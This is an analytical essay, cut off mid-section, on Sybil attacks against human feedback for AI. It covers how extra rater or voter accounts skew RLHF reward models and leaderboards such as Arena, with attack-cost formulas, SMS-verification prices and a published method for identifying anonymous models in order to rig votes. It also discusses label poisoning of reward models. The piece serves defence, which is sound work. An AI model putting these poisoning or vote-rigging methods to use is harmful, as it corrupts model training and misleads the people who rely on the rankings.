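# Identity verification and proof of personhood for people who give feedback to AI systems

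## How human feedback is collected and what a second account gains

Identity verification means establishing who a person is, usually by comparing them with an official document. Proof of personhood has the narrower aim of showing that a real person is behind an account and, in most versions, that they have no other account, without necessarily learning their name. Both matter to companies that build AI systems, because these companies use human judgements to train and rank their models, and they collect those judgements through online accounts held by people whom nobody at the company has met.

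Some people who give feedback to AI systems are raters, whom a company pays, usually through a vendor, to judge or write model answers. Others are product users, who give unpaid feedback by voting on a public site or pressing a thumbs-up button in a chatbot. Both raters and product users can open second accounts. Each account beyond a person's first is an extra identity, and security researchers call the use of many extra identities a Sybil attack. How much an extra identity benefits its owner depends on how developers use the judgements they collect.

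### From comparisons to scores

The best-known use of human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to respond to users' questions. Next, it collects human preferences and uses them to train a second model, called the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, it adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

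Giving feedback is a small, repetitive task. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Some forms offer finer grades, such as an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but developers have often reduced even these to a record of which answer the person preferred.

To get from wins and losses to scores, the most common kind of reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score s and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

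P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the chance that A is preferred is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which in practice means raising the winner's score relative to the loser's in each pair. The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra part that outputs the score, so training on one pair also affects the scores of answers that nobody has compared. Developers want this because no one could label every possible answer, but it also means that a false label can do damage well beyond its own pair.

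A leaderboard uses the same formula more simply. On Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, these votes feed a Bradley-Terry ranking, which scores each model rather than each answer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard.

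Neither procedure has an answer key. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. A rater who deliberately picks the worse answer can therefore look a lot like one with unusual taste, which is one reason to check accounts as well as answers.

Developers now also use AI systems as judges, and outsiders do not know how much the newest models rely on human preferences and how much on machine ones. Developers still pay for human comparisons, and in Lambert's example a smaller contract costs about $500,000 for weekly batches delivered over six weeks.

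### Vendors, voting sites and products

Most developers that buy such a contract never meet the raters. Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries supplying human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO. Some are outsourcing firms such as Sama and TELUS Digital, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others are crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker and Scale AI, where large pools of people take on tasks online. Extra identities are mainly a problem for crowdwork, because a platform that identifies its workers only by their accounts cannot easily tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

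Sign-up at these platforms has become fairly demanding. Outlier, which Scale AI operates, claims more than 900,000 verified experts and advertises work in 52 countries. Its *Frequently asked questions* lists a valid ID and a mobile phone from the applicant's country of residence, a résumé, and a LinkedIn profile. Applicants then go through skill screening and identity verification, and the general part of the process takes 30 to 90 minutes. Terminal, a company that brings people into Outlier projects, has a guide called *outlier faqs* that adds a two-factor login and, at the end, a payment method. Another platform, Mindrift, requires a photograph of a government ID and a selfie, and an outside company, Persona, compares the two. Mindrift's *Let’s get real* lists preventing multiple accounts as one reason for this check.

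Arena asks for far less. Anyone can try the site without logging in. Arena's instructions of April 2026 say that opening an account requires a Google login or a non-temporary email address, and don't mention a phone number or an ID. An account gives higher usage limits and some extra features. Members can vote as often as they like within those limits, but only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

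Companies that run chatbots and image generators collect ratings from their customers, either as thumbs up or down on a single answer or by showing two answers and asking which is better. Lambert writes that applications differ in whether these ratings are used to train the next model or only to compare versions. Giving feedback usually requires no separate sign-up, so raters face only whatever check the company makes before opening an ordinary account. A company that wants customers has good reason to keep that check short.

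### The earner and the steerer

Some people open extra accounts to get more paid work, or work that the vendor reserves for people in another country. Others do it to change what a model learns or where it ranks.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which drew on more than 50 interviews with workers at Outlier and its competitors, shows why someone doing this work for money might want a second account. One rater in Britain started at $15 an hour, with unpaid training. Others described what they call the empty queue, when they get no tasks for days, then an email at one in the morning about work that is gone by breakfast. If the vendor hands out tasks account by account, a second account gives a worker another chance to get them. It could also let a worker return after a suspension. One rater in India, who compared two models' answers to the same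 prompt, told the reporters that Outlier suspended their account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing for the work already done.

A rater's country affects pay and access. Outlier's rates vary with location as well as expertise. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), a statement about the company's older gig platform, described regular pay reviews that took account of local rent, healthcare and transport. Setting pay this way gives a rater in a cheap country a reason to appear to live in an expensive one. EBIT, whose help pages guide workers through Outlier's verification, attributes the ID requirement to past misuse of accounts with VPNs, which make a connection seem to come from somewhere else. EBIT gives no figures, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

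Someone who wants to steer models gains influence from a second account. Arena, then called LMArena, told its visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. Feedback given inside products may offer even more influence. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed, with small open models in a laboratory setting, that one ordinary user's up and down votes can shift what a model says. Vendor work is harder to use this way. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier hides its clients behind code names, and most raters do not know whose model they are judging. Someone who wants to harm a particular developer would therefore not know which tasks to target, but this would not hinder someone who wants to push every model towards the same opinion.

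One person with extra accounts can reverse the result of a small vote. Suppose a developer wants ten judgements on answers A and B, and ten different people would split six to four in favour of A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A ahead by ln(6/4), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the next judge prefers A. If one of the people who prefer B holds three of the ten accounts, and the two extra accounts take places that two supporters of A would have filled, the count becomes six to four in favour of B, even though the eight people who took part are evenly divided. B now leads by the same 0.41, and a language model trained on the result moves towards B.

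On a public site, extra accounts can vote without displacing anyone. Two more votes for B, added to the original ten, would tie the count at six each. Each added account shifts the margin by one vote, whereas one that displaces an honest opponent shifts it by two. Real tallies are much larger, but neighbours on a leaderboard can be close. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a simulated attack on Chatbot Arena changed the ranking with roughly a thousand votes.

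Arena lets one person vote repeatedly, so a steerer needs more accounts only because the site limits how much each account can do and looks for accounts that behave strangely. Spreading the votes over many accounts gets around the limits and makes each account look more ordinary.

In the same ten-rater vote, the earner with three accounts does not care whether A or B wins, and may give the same hasty answer three times. The developer then pays for ten opinions but gets eight, one of them counted three times. Some evidence suggests that this is the lesser harm. In *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, flipping preference labels at random barely changed the reward model, while flipping a few per cent of carefully chosen labels made it much worse at judging safety. This is reassuring only if careless answers are random. An earner who saves time by always choosing the longer answer, on all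 three accounts, trains the reward model to score long answers higher.

### Five things a check may establish

An account check can establish any of five separate things: that the account holder is human, that they are unique (they have not enrolled before), that they have a known legal identity, that they are eligible for the work by country or expertise, and that they are the person now doing the work. A check can establish one of these without helping to establish the other four, though companies tend to speak of "verification" as something an account either has or lacks.

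A CAPTCHA is a small test, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs, that people should pass and automated programs should fail. A person with three accounts can pass it three times. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* considers requiring a CAPTCHA for every vote on Chatbot Arena, more to raise the attacker's costs than to block the attack, since automated solving services will pass each test for a fee. The total fee depends on the number of votes, whether they come from one account or thirty, so a CAPTCHA per vote doesn't make an extra account more expensive. A CAPTCHA at sign-up adds the fee for solving one CAPTCHA to the price of each account.

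Checking that a person is unique requires comparing them with other people. A service could scan each newcomer's face and search for a match among everyone already enrolled, without keeping any names. If the search works, nobody gets a second account. But it doesn't show whether the newcomer lives in Kenya or Canada, knows any cardiology, or has an account with a rival service.

Matching a selfie to an ID photograph ties an applicant to a legal identity. According to the US General Services Administration, the software tries to determine whether the two pictures show the same person. It does not compare the applicant with other applicants, so somebody could open one account with a passport and another with a driving licence unless the vendor also searches its records for repeated names or faces. Many vendors may well do so, but that search is a separate uniqueness check.

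Outlier advertises up to $50 an hour for a cardiology expert. An unsupervised skills test for eligibility can show that whoever took it knows some cardiology, but not who that person is. A cardiologist could take it for a cousin, or take it twice under two names.

The last of the five, that the right person is doing the work, is the easiest to overlook because a login seems to prove it. CrowdGen, the crowdwork platform of the vendor Appen, has new workers enter a six-digit code from an authenticator app. The code shows that someone has access to the phone or the secret stored on it, but a worker can read the code to a friend who then logs in. Comparing a new selfie at the start of each session with the one from enrolment would give better evidence, though it would also miss someone who had enrolled twice and used the same face for both accounts. Mindrift normally checks ID only once. The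 check can establish whose documents were used to open an account, but that person may later sell the account or rent it out, and the platform would still list it as verified.

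## How the price of an extra account decides whether an attack pays

The term Sybil attack dates from the 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, in which Douceur asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two others, known to it only through their messages, are separate machines. A trusted authority can vouch that they are. Without one, the computer has to give each of them a task that one machine could not do for both, such as solving a hard puzzle in a short time.

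Douceur proved that a machine with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass such tasks as ten participants. Everyone also has to do the task at the same moment, because otherwise an attacker can reuse one machine to pass it any number of times. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either, because an attacker with enough accepted identities to supply the required vouchers can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that no large system could realistically meet the conditions for keeping extra identities out.

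Douceur's proof doesn't apply to most companies, because they rely on an authority of some kind, such as a phone company, an email provider or a passport office. Douceur pointed out that a company's identity check then depends on decisions that other organizations make for other reasons. One storage system at the time told its machines apart by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have undermined that method. A voting site that accepts Google logins likewise depends on how hard Google makes it to open another account.

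An authority does not rule out extra identities, since people can deceive it, bribe it, or pass its check honestly and then hand over the account. Douceur's proof does not establish this, because it covers only systems without an authority. For any check, a company that collects feedback still needs to know what one more account costs and whether it is worth that much to anyone.

### What it costs to move a model up a leaderboard

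*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of an attack on Chatbot Arena. Because the models are unnamed, an attacker who wants to promote one must first learn to recognise it. Asking "Who are you?" worked more than 90% of the time, but the site threw out votes from conversations that mentioned a model's name. So the researchers collected many answers from each model to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. With the best prompts, the classifier recognised most target models with over 95% accuracy.

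The total cost of the attack is

c_detector + ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action

Here c_detector is the one-time cost of building the classifier, and N is the number of actions the attack needs. An action is either a vote or a prompt that the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows. The site permits at most m actions per account, so the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. The cost of obtaining one account, or the cost per extra identity, is c_account, and c_action is the cost of each action. If the site sets no limits, one account is enough and the classifier makes up nearly all of the cost. The researchers put the classifier's cost at no more than $440, for 200 prompts at $2.20 each.

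To estimate N, they ran a simulation on 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker submitted prompts, voted when the classifier reported the target model, and otherwise abstained. They assumed the classifier was wrong 5% of the time and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from second place to first after 696 votes and 45,000 interactions. The attacker needed so many interactions because the site drew its pairs almost evenly from more than a hundred models, so the target turned up only about once in 65 tries.

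Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. Llama 13B climbed four places with 381 false votes, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 3,127 to climb from fifth to first. According to the paper's text, every one-place move took fewer than 1,000 votes, but in its results, moving GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures indicate the rough scale of an attack but not how many votes one would need today.

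Suppose the site allows 100 interactions per account. The attacker who needs 45,000 interactions then needs 450 accounts. The table compares a price of $0.26 per account, for passing a weak check such as a code sent to a rented phone number, with $70 for an account that has already passed a stricter check.

| Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.26 each | Cost at $70 each |
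|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | $11.70 | $3,150 |
| 100 | 450 | $117 | $31,500 |
| 10 | 4,500 | $1,170 | $315,000 |

At 100 interactions and $0.26 per account, the accounts cost less than the classifier, and the check adds very little to the attack's cost. At $70 per account, the whole attack costs about $32,000, excluding any cost per action. That would deter a prankster but might not deter a company that wants its model ranked first, given that a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000.

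The table also shows that a site can make an attack ten times more expensive without changing its identity check, by allowing each account a tenth as many interactions. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how much honest users interact, for example by setting it at the median. Users in their data cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so most would not notice a tight limit, but it would cut off the most active ones.

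Raising c_action makes an attack more expensive regardless of the number of accounts. If the site ignored votes on any prompt that someone had used before, the attacker would have to spend about $2.20 on a new prompt and classifier for each interaction, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. A company promoting its own model could avoid most of this cost, because it can recognize its model's answers by marking them in ways that only it can detect or by keeping a record of them.

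### What the site did about it

The researchers told Chatbot Arena about the attack in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on use, and a system for spotting malicious users. By January 2025 it was adding Google's reCAPTCHA and a login, which the researchers warned may change how people take part. The login was in use by April 2026, though visitors could still try the site without it. At the time of the paper, the site's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

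The paper also tests a way to catch attackers by their votes. Honest users tend to agree about which models are better, so the site can calculate how unlikely a user's voting record would be if that user were honest, and flag the users with the most unlikely records. The test detected an attacker who always voted for the target model and voted at random between other models, but missed one who followed the public ranking whenever the target was absent.

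In response, the researchers proposed publishing a slightly false ranking. An attacker who copies it makes mistakes that honest voters don't make, so the test works again. But this makes the leaderboard less accurate for everybody, which seems a serious drawback when accuracy is the point of having one. The test also flags some honest people with unusual taste. The researchers set it to flag one honest user in a hundred, which would be nearly 4,800 people among the users in their data.

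### What an extra account brings in

The formula covers only the attacker's costs. The gain is easier to work out for an earner than for a steerer, because an earner wants money. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, consider a reward R that a service divides equally among accounts. If one person holds x accounts at a cost of c each, and everyone else holds y accounts between them, that person ends up with

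R × x/(x + y) − c × x

In the paper's example, the reward is 10, other people hold three accounts, and each account costs 0.1. After paying for accounts, a person makes 2.4 with one and 3.8 with two, so the cost does not deter them from opening a second. By the same formula, that person would make the most with fourteen accounts.

The second account adds 1.5 to the person's share of the reward, so it is profitable until an account costs 1.5, fifteen times the price in the example. With many participants, this break-even price is close to what one ordinary account earns. A check therefore deters people who are after the money when an extra account costs about as much as it will earn, so the right price varies considerably with the kind of work.

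Paid rating resembles this model when a vendor has too few tasks for everyone and allocates them by account. But an earner buys an account once and may use it for months. At $15 an hour, the starting rate of one British rater whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, a $70 account pays for itself in less than five hours of work that the rater would not otherwise have had. The account price that brought the leaderboard attack to $32,000 therefore does little to deter this person. Having to do the work limits the earner more, since a second account is worth nothing in a week when the first one keeps them busy.

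A vendor could give attackers more to lose by withholding the first month's pay until it has checked an account again. This would also delay pay for honest raters, some of whom need the money that week.

### Voting rules that ignore extra accounts

Economists call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can ever gain by taking part under more than one identity. A developer could count votes with such a rule, but *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) explains how little these rules can do. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because extra accounts can reverse its result. With two options, the best false-name-proof rule is to choose an option if every vote favours it and otherwise to toss a coin, so if a hundred people prefer A and one prefers B, each option has an even chance of winning.

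Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, start from the weaker requirement that nobody should gain by repeating the same vote, and add that nobody should do worse by voting than by staying away. Together, these requirements mean that a copy of an existing vote can't help or hurt the person who casts it. The copy must therefore leave the result unchanged, so the rule can't take account of how many people hold a view. They prove that no such rule can treat all the options alike unless it uses chance. Bradley-Terry scores depend on how often each side wins, so a leaderboard or reward model that uses them will always give extra accounts some influence.

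The results are more encouraging if identities cost something. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule under which a tie gives A a 50% chance of winning and each vote by which A leads adds one percentage point, so a lead of 50 makes victory certain. An extra vote is worth at most a hundredth of what its owner would give to see A win, so nobody buys an account that costs more than that. The rule can pick the less popular option when the lead is under 50, but results that close are rare in a large electorate. Wagman and Conitzer proved in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that, under the best rule of this type, the chance of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Their result is much weaker when people can share the cost of extra votes, as a company or a campaign group can.

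The lottery rule works because it removes the sudden jump from losing to winning. Developers are unlikely to choose between models by lottery, but they can do something similar by considering how far apart two scores are, not just which is higher. Two models with nearly equal scores then get nearly the same treatment, so an attacker gains less by pushing one past the other. A public ranking keeps the jump when it gives first place to a model that is only slightly ahead.

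A vote can still produce the right result when some people hold several accounts. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* covers services that can reduce extra identities but not eliminate them, and models the number each voter holds as partly random. If supporters of two options are equally likely to hold extra accounts, the extra votes should largely cancel out in a large vote, but not if only one side has organised to get them.

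### How much preference data has to be false

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how much false data it takes to change what a reward model learns. That amount varies a great deal with which labels are false. In the *SAFER* experiments, the few per cent of labels that caused the damage were carefully chosen.

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons and lets each account supply 500. An attacker could supply 3% of them with six accounts, for $420 at $70 each. But raters don't choose which comparisons they receive, so the attacker would see only about 3% of those where a false label would do the most harm. The *SAFER* result better describes someone who can pick labels from the whole dataset, such as an employee of the vendor, than a rater with six accounts.

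The protection is weaker on narrow subjects. If only 200 of the 100,000 comparisons concern a particular medicine, 20 false labels make up a tenth of the direct evidence about it. The protection is weaker still for feedback inside products, because users write their own prompts and can return to the same subject every day. This may be part of why a single user could shift what small models said in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. Developers should therefore check the share of false feedback on each subject, because a low share across the whole dataset can hide a high share on one subject.

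### When checking some of the accounts is enough

Strict checks are expensive and intrusive, so a company benefits if it can apply them to only some accounts. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposed collecting the votes and then deciding whom to check. An attacker with several accounts can show genuine identification for only one of them. The company removes any account that does not respond to a check and recounts the votes.

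For a majority vote, the service needs to check one more account on the winning side than there are votes on the losing side. In the ten-account vote from the previous section, B led six to four because one person held three of B's accounts. The service asks five of B's six accounts for identification. At least two of these belong to the attacker, who can verify only one. The service removes the accounts that fail the check and repeats the process if B still leads. The final count is four to four, which matches how the eight real people voted, and nobody who voted for A has to show identification.

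Conitzer also proved a general condition under which nobody has a reason to use extra identities. The service must check at least two accounts in every group that might belong to one person and would have benefited that person if it did. If the service checks fewer in any such group, someone could still gain from using extra identities.

How much effort this saves depends on the margin. If A beats B by 900 votes to 100, the service has to check 101 of the thousand accounts, but if A wins by 501 to 499, it has to check 500. The saving is smallest in close contests, which a few extra accounts can decide. The method also assumes that honest people answer when asked. On a site where most visitors would rather lose their vote than send in a passport, the method would mostly remove honest votes.

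A random sample can reveal large attacks. If a company checks 1% of its accounts and one attacker holds 450 of them, the sample has a 94% chance of including at least two of the attacker's accounts. For someone who holds three accounts to earn extra money, that chance is about one in 3,400. Removing only the sampled accounts would leave the large attacker with well over 400, so the company has to follow up with a wider search. The company will also notice the attacker's missing replies only if honest people nearly always reply. A vendor can arrange that by making pay depend on a reply, but a voting site can't.

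Checking only the most influential accounts is easy to get wrong. If a site asks for identification from anyone who goes beyond 100 interactions, an attacker will stop at 100 and open 450 accounts. The threshold becomes m in the cost formula. Limiting the combined influence of all unchecked accounts helps. If their combined votes could not close the gap between two models, the number of people behind them doesn't matter. For training data, the equivalent is to keep the unchecked share of comparisons on each subject below the level at which false labels would change the model.

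### Offering forgers money to reveal the price

All of these calculations need the cost per extra identity, and companies that know it rarely publish it. Porobov (2026), in *The Price of Forgery*, proposes to find it by paying attackers. He defines the price of forgery as the dollar cost of forging an identity that a given check will accept. His protocol, Upala, sets up a pool of money for people who have passed a particular check. Any of them can take a fixed payment from the pool at any time, but doing so permanently destroys their identity there.

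The payment starts low and rises in steps, perhaps once a day. When the number of people who cash in during one step exceeds a preset threshold, the organisers record the payment as the price of forgery, lower it sharply and start again. Within each step they also enlarge the pool, for example from $1,000 to $5,000, because a forger with set-up costs won't bother with a small pool.

Porobov sees the money that forgers take as the price of information, much like a reward for reporting a software bug. I think the comparison is fair but limited.

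If forgers empty a pool at $20, the check costs at most $20 to beat, and a company may well prefer to learn this from a pool of known size than from an attack. But Porobov works for the project that develops Upala and reports no completed auction, so the argument for Upala depends on its design.

A small market can give the wrong price. Suppose a forger must spend $2,000 on equipment and then $5 per identity. With a pool of $1,000, the forger never takes part, whatever the payment per identity. With $5,000, forging breaks even at a payment of $8.33, and with $100,000 at about $5.10. The check is equally weak in all three cases. Porobov accepts that the price depends on the size of the pool, but an offer nobody takes is therefore weak evidence that the check is strong. Forgers may also not have heard of the offer, or may have better uses for their accounts. A person who can earn hundreds of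 dollars through a verified rater account won't destroy it for $20.

The organisers can also make an offer that looks serious but is too small to test the check. A pool of $1,000 at $50 per identity can pay only twenty people. If the threshold is 25, the auction can never record a price of $50, and a company could advertise that its check survived the test. A rival could also make the check look weaker than it is. If accounts really cost $40, the rival could buy 50 of them and sell them in the auction for $10 each, which would make the check look four times weaker at a net cost of $1,500.

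Honest people may also take the payment when it is worth more to them than the account. Porobov counts this as part of the measurement, since an attacker could have bribed the same people. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on how poor the members are as well as how good the check is. The possibility of bribery also casts doubt on his claim that the price of forgery for a user with three independent verifications is roughly the sum of their separate prices. An attacker who pays one willing person to pass all three checks may not have to pay three times.

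Members of the Idena network prove they are human by solving puzzles at the same fixed moment, much as Douceur's argument requires, so one person could not easily take the test twice. By 2022, though, an operator could get a validated account by paying its holder roughly $20 a month, and a handful of operators controlled around 40% of the network.

Prices also change with demand, as Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note for identities bought from a third party. An attacker who wants 450 accounts this week may use up the cheap ones and pay more for the rest, so the table above could understate the cost of a sudden attack. Steady demand lowers prices if it attracts more sellers or spreads their set-up costs over more accounts. The auction itself adds to demand, and Porobov writes that a pool of $1,000,000 might encourage forgers to develop new methods, which they could then use against every other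 service with the same check.

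## Phone and payment checks

In the usual phone check, a company sends a short code by text message (SMS) to the number a new user provides, and the user types the code into the sign-up page. Companies meant this to confirm that a human is opening the account, but a program can read a text message too, so the check shows only that whoever is signing up can receive messages at that number. Sellers advertise what they charge to get past the check.

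### What happens to the number

Before sending the code, the company can look up the number's type and carrier. OpenAI doesn't accept landlines, premium-rate numbers or VoIP numbers (which work over the internet rather than a mobile network), and its help page *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP* says these types are often associated with fraud or abuse. If the number passes, the company sends the code. Once the user enters it correctly, the company stores the number with the account and can then limit how many accounts use that number.

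An attacker needs more than one phone number only if the company limits how many accounts each number can open. Without a limit, an attacker could use one phone to receive a thousand codes and open a thousand accounts. The lookup makes numbers more expensive by ruling out the cheap ones, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reusing the same number.

According to OpenAI's *Phone only signups*, one phone number can verify at most three accounts. If a user deletes an account, OpenAI removes the number from its system after 30 days and the user can sign up with it again, unless OpenAI had disabled the account for breaking its rules. Someone could therefore open about twelve accounts a year in sequence with one number. This would help a steerer only if OpenAI keeps using the feedback from deleted accounts.

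The same page describes a user with two accounts under different email addresses, neither of which has ever gone through phone verification. That user needs only another email address to open another account, so a limit on accounts per phone number has no effect. The limit can also block the wrong person, because carriers reassign old numbers and earlier owners may have used up the allowance.

### What a code costs

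*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of an SMS verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The vendors run SIM farms, which use thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers to receive codes for customers. The researchers found seventeen vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. COTSI's *Methodology* lists five of them as the basis for the price index, but according to the university's announcement, the index uses four at a time and keeps others in reserve. The index's average prices give more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock.

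The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table's last column applies these prices to the 450 accounts in the previous section's leaderboard example.

| Country of the number | Average price per verification | Cost of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $36 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $45 |
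| United States | $0.26 | $117 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,458 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $2,219 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID, both of which make it more expensive to fill a farm with local SIM cards. Because both countries have expensive SIM cards and ID rules, we can't tell from their prices alone how much of the difference comes from the ID rules. Min reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* that the researchers believe SIM regulation and enforced ID checks would raise the cost of fake accounts.

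Two recent laws may provide better evidence. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, but it had not yet taken effect when the study was published. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, though vendors based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

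A verification code can cost much less than a SIM card because each company counts only the accounts on its own service. A seller can use one card on hundreds of platforms, recover its cost by selling codes for popular ones such as Facebook and Telegram, and sell the other codes for very little. A $10 card used once on each of a hundred platforms would pay for itself at ten cents a code.

When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. They attributed much of the gap to virtual numbers, which often carry data identifying them as business lines, so a platform that looks up the number can reject them. If the buyer pays the average US price for every attempt, including failures, a working verification would cost about $1.24 at the first success rate and less than $0.29 at the second. The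 lookup can therefore make an extra account several times more expensive, but the price is still very low.

Strict SIM rules in one country do little to protect a service that accepts numbers from everywhere, since an attacker can buy the cheapest. The researchers saw signs of this in account prices during the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other people can see which country a number comes from. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can pass for a local one in another. Votes on AI models don't display a phone number either, so Japan's higher prices protect a voting site only if it rejects numbers from cheaper countries.

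A rater vendor can be stricter. Outlier requires a local number, so an earner who claims to live in Japan needs a Japanese one. At the average prices above, the number adds about five dollars to the cost of pretending to live in Japan, compared with ten cents for Britain. Outlier also requires a LinkedIn profile, and a verification for one cost $0.11 on average worldwide.

COTSI includes OpenAI among the platforms it tracks, but neither its methodology page nor the university's announcement lists a price for OpenAI or any other AI service. COTSI puts the price of a typical verification at around 50 cents. Someone paid $15 an hour earns that in two minutes, and even the Japanese price takes only twenty minutes to earn.

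### Charging a card and paying a rater

A payment check on product users works much like a phone check. The company charges a card, the issuing bank approves the payment, and the company records the card to limit how many accounts can use it. But one person can hold several cards, some banks let a customer create many virtual card numbers for a single account, and shops sell prepaid cards. A company can often recognise and refuse prepaid cards, but it then loses some honest customers who have no bank account.

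How much a card check adds to the cost of an extra identity depends mostly on whether the company keeps the money. If it makes a small test charge and then refunds it, the attacker pays only for another card number. If it accepts feedback only from subscribers who pay $20 a month, 450 accounts cost $9,000 for one month, plus the price of the cards. That is far more than the cost of any phone check in the table. But the company would then get no feedback from people who use the free version, who may want different things from a chatbot.

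Vendors need to know where to send raters' pay, and a US company that pays freelancers normally also collects a tax form with the person's name and taxpayer number. The vendor can compare these details across rater accounts with an ordinary database search. If three rater accounts list the same bank account, one person probably controls all three. A couple with a joint bank account would match too, so the vendor should ask before it suspends anyone.

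An earner who wants a second income from the same vendor therefore needs a second payout account and, if the vendor requires a tax form, a second name. A friend or relative could supply both but might want a share. If the extra account earns $150 a week and the friend keeps a fifth, the extra identity costs $30 a week for as long as the earner uses it, whereas an SMS code costs a few cents once. The friend may ask for more after being taxed on the full $150.

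A steerer can submit false judgements and never withdraw the pay, so a vendor that compares payout details only when it sends money will never examine the account. The vendor could require working payout details before the first task, for example by sending a few cents and asking how much arrived. The steerer would then need a real payout account for each identity. The vendor could also look for raters who work for weeks without withdrawing anything, although some honest raters let their balance build up.

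Payout checks may also come too late to protect the model. If the vendor delivers comparisons every week but compares bank details only when it pays each month, the developer may already have trained on several batches. The vendor can withhold the earner's pay, but the developer still has to find and remove the false comparisons. People who vote on Arena or use the rating buttons in chatbots aren't paid, so there are no payout details to compare.

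### The phone rule in Community Notes

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, has the same problem as a site that ranks AI models. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and the ratings determine which notes the public sees. X's representative told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that a contributor needs a verified phone number and an account in good standing that is at least six months old. When the programme opened in India, The Mobile Indian's *X Community Notes now available in India* reported that the number also had to come from a trusted carrier and could not be in use by another Community Notes account.

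These conditions date from the programme's early days, when it was called Birdwatch and X was still Twitter. Twitter's *Signing up* explained that the conditions made contributors more likely to be real people rather than bots or adversaries, and warned that Twitter might change them. X now directs applicants to a separate guide for the eligibility rules, so the details may have changed since the Indian launch. The carrier rule has also kept out some willing volunteers. TechCrunch reported that many people complained that their network did not qualify.

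Meta's *Community Notes* describes a looser rule for Meta's version, which requires contributors to have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. If an authenticator app counts as the second factor, an attacker can avoid paying for phone numbers, because one phone can produce codes for any number of accounts.

An X verification cost $0.10 on average worldwide, so ten would cost a dollar. The trusted-carrier rule probably excludes the cheapest numbers, but even at the Japanese average ten would cost less than $50. Whether the phone rule protects Community Notes therefore depends on how much ten accounts can do. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested this on the core of the algorithm, which predicts each rating as

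rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. If only like-minded people praise a note, their shared viewpoint accounts for the praise and i_n stays low. The public sees the note only when i_n exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40, and passing it normally requires support from people who tend to disagree with each other.

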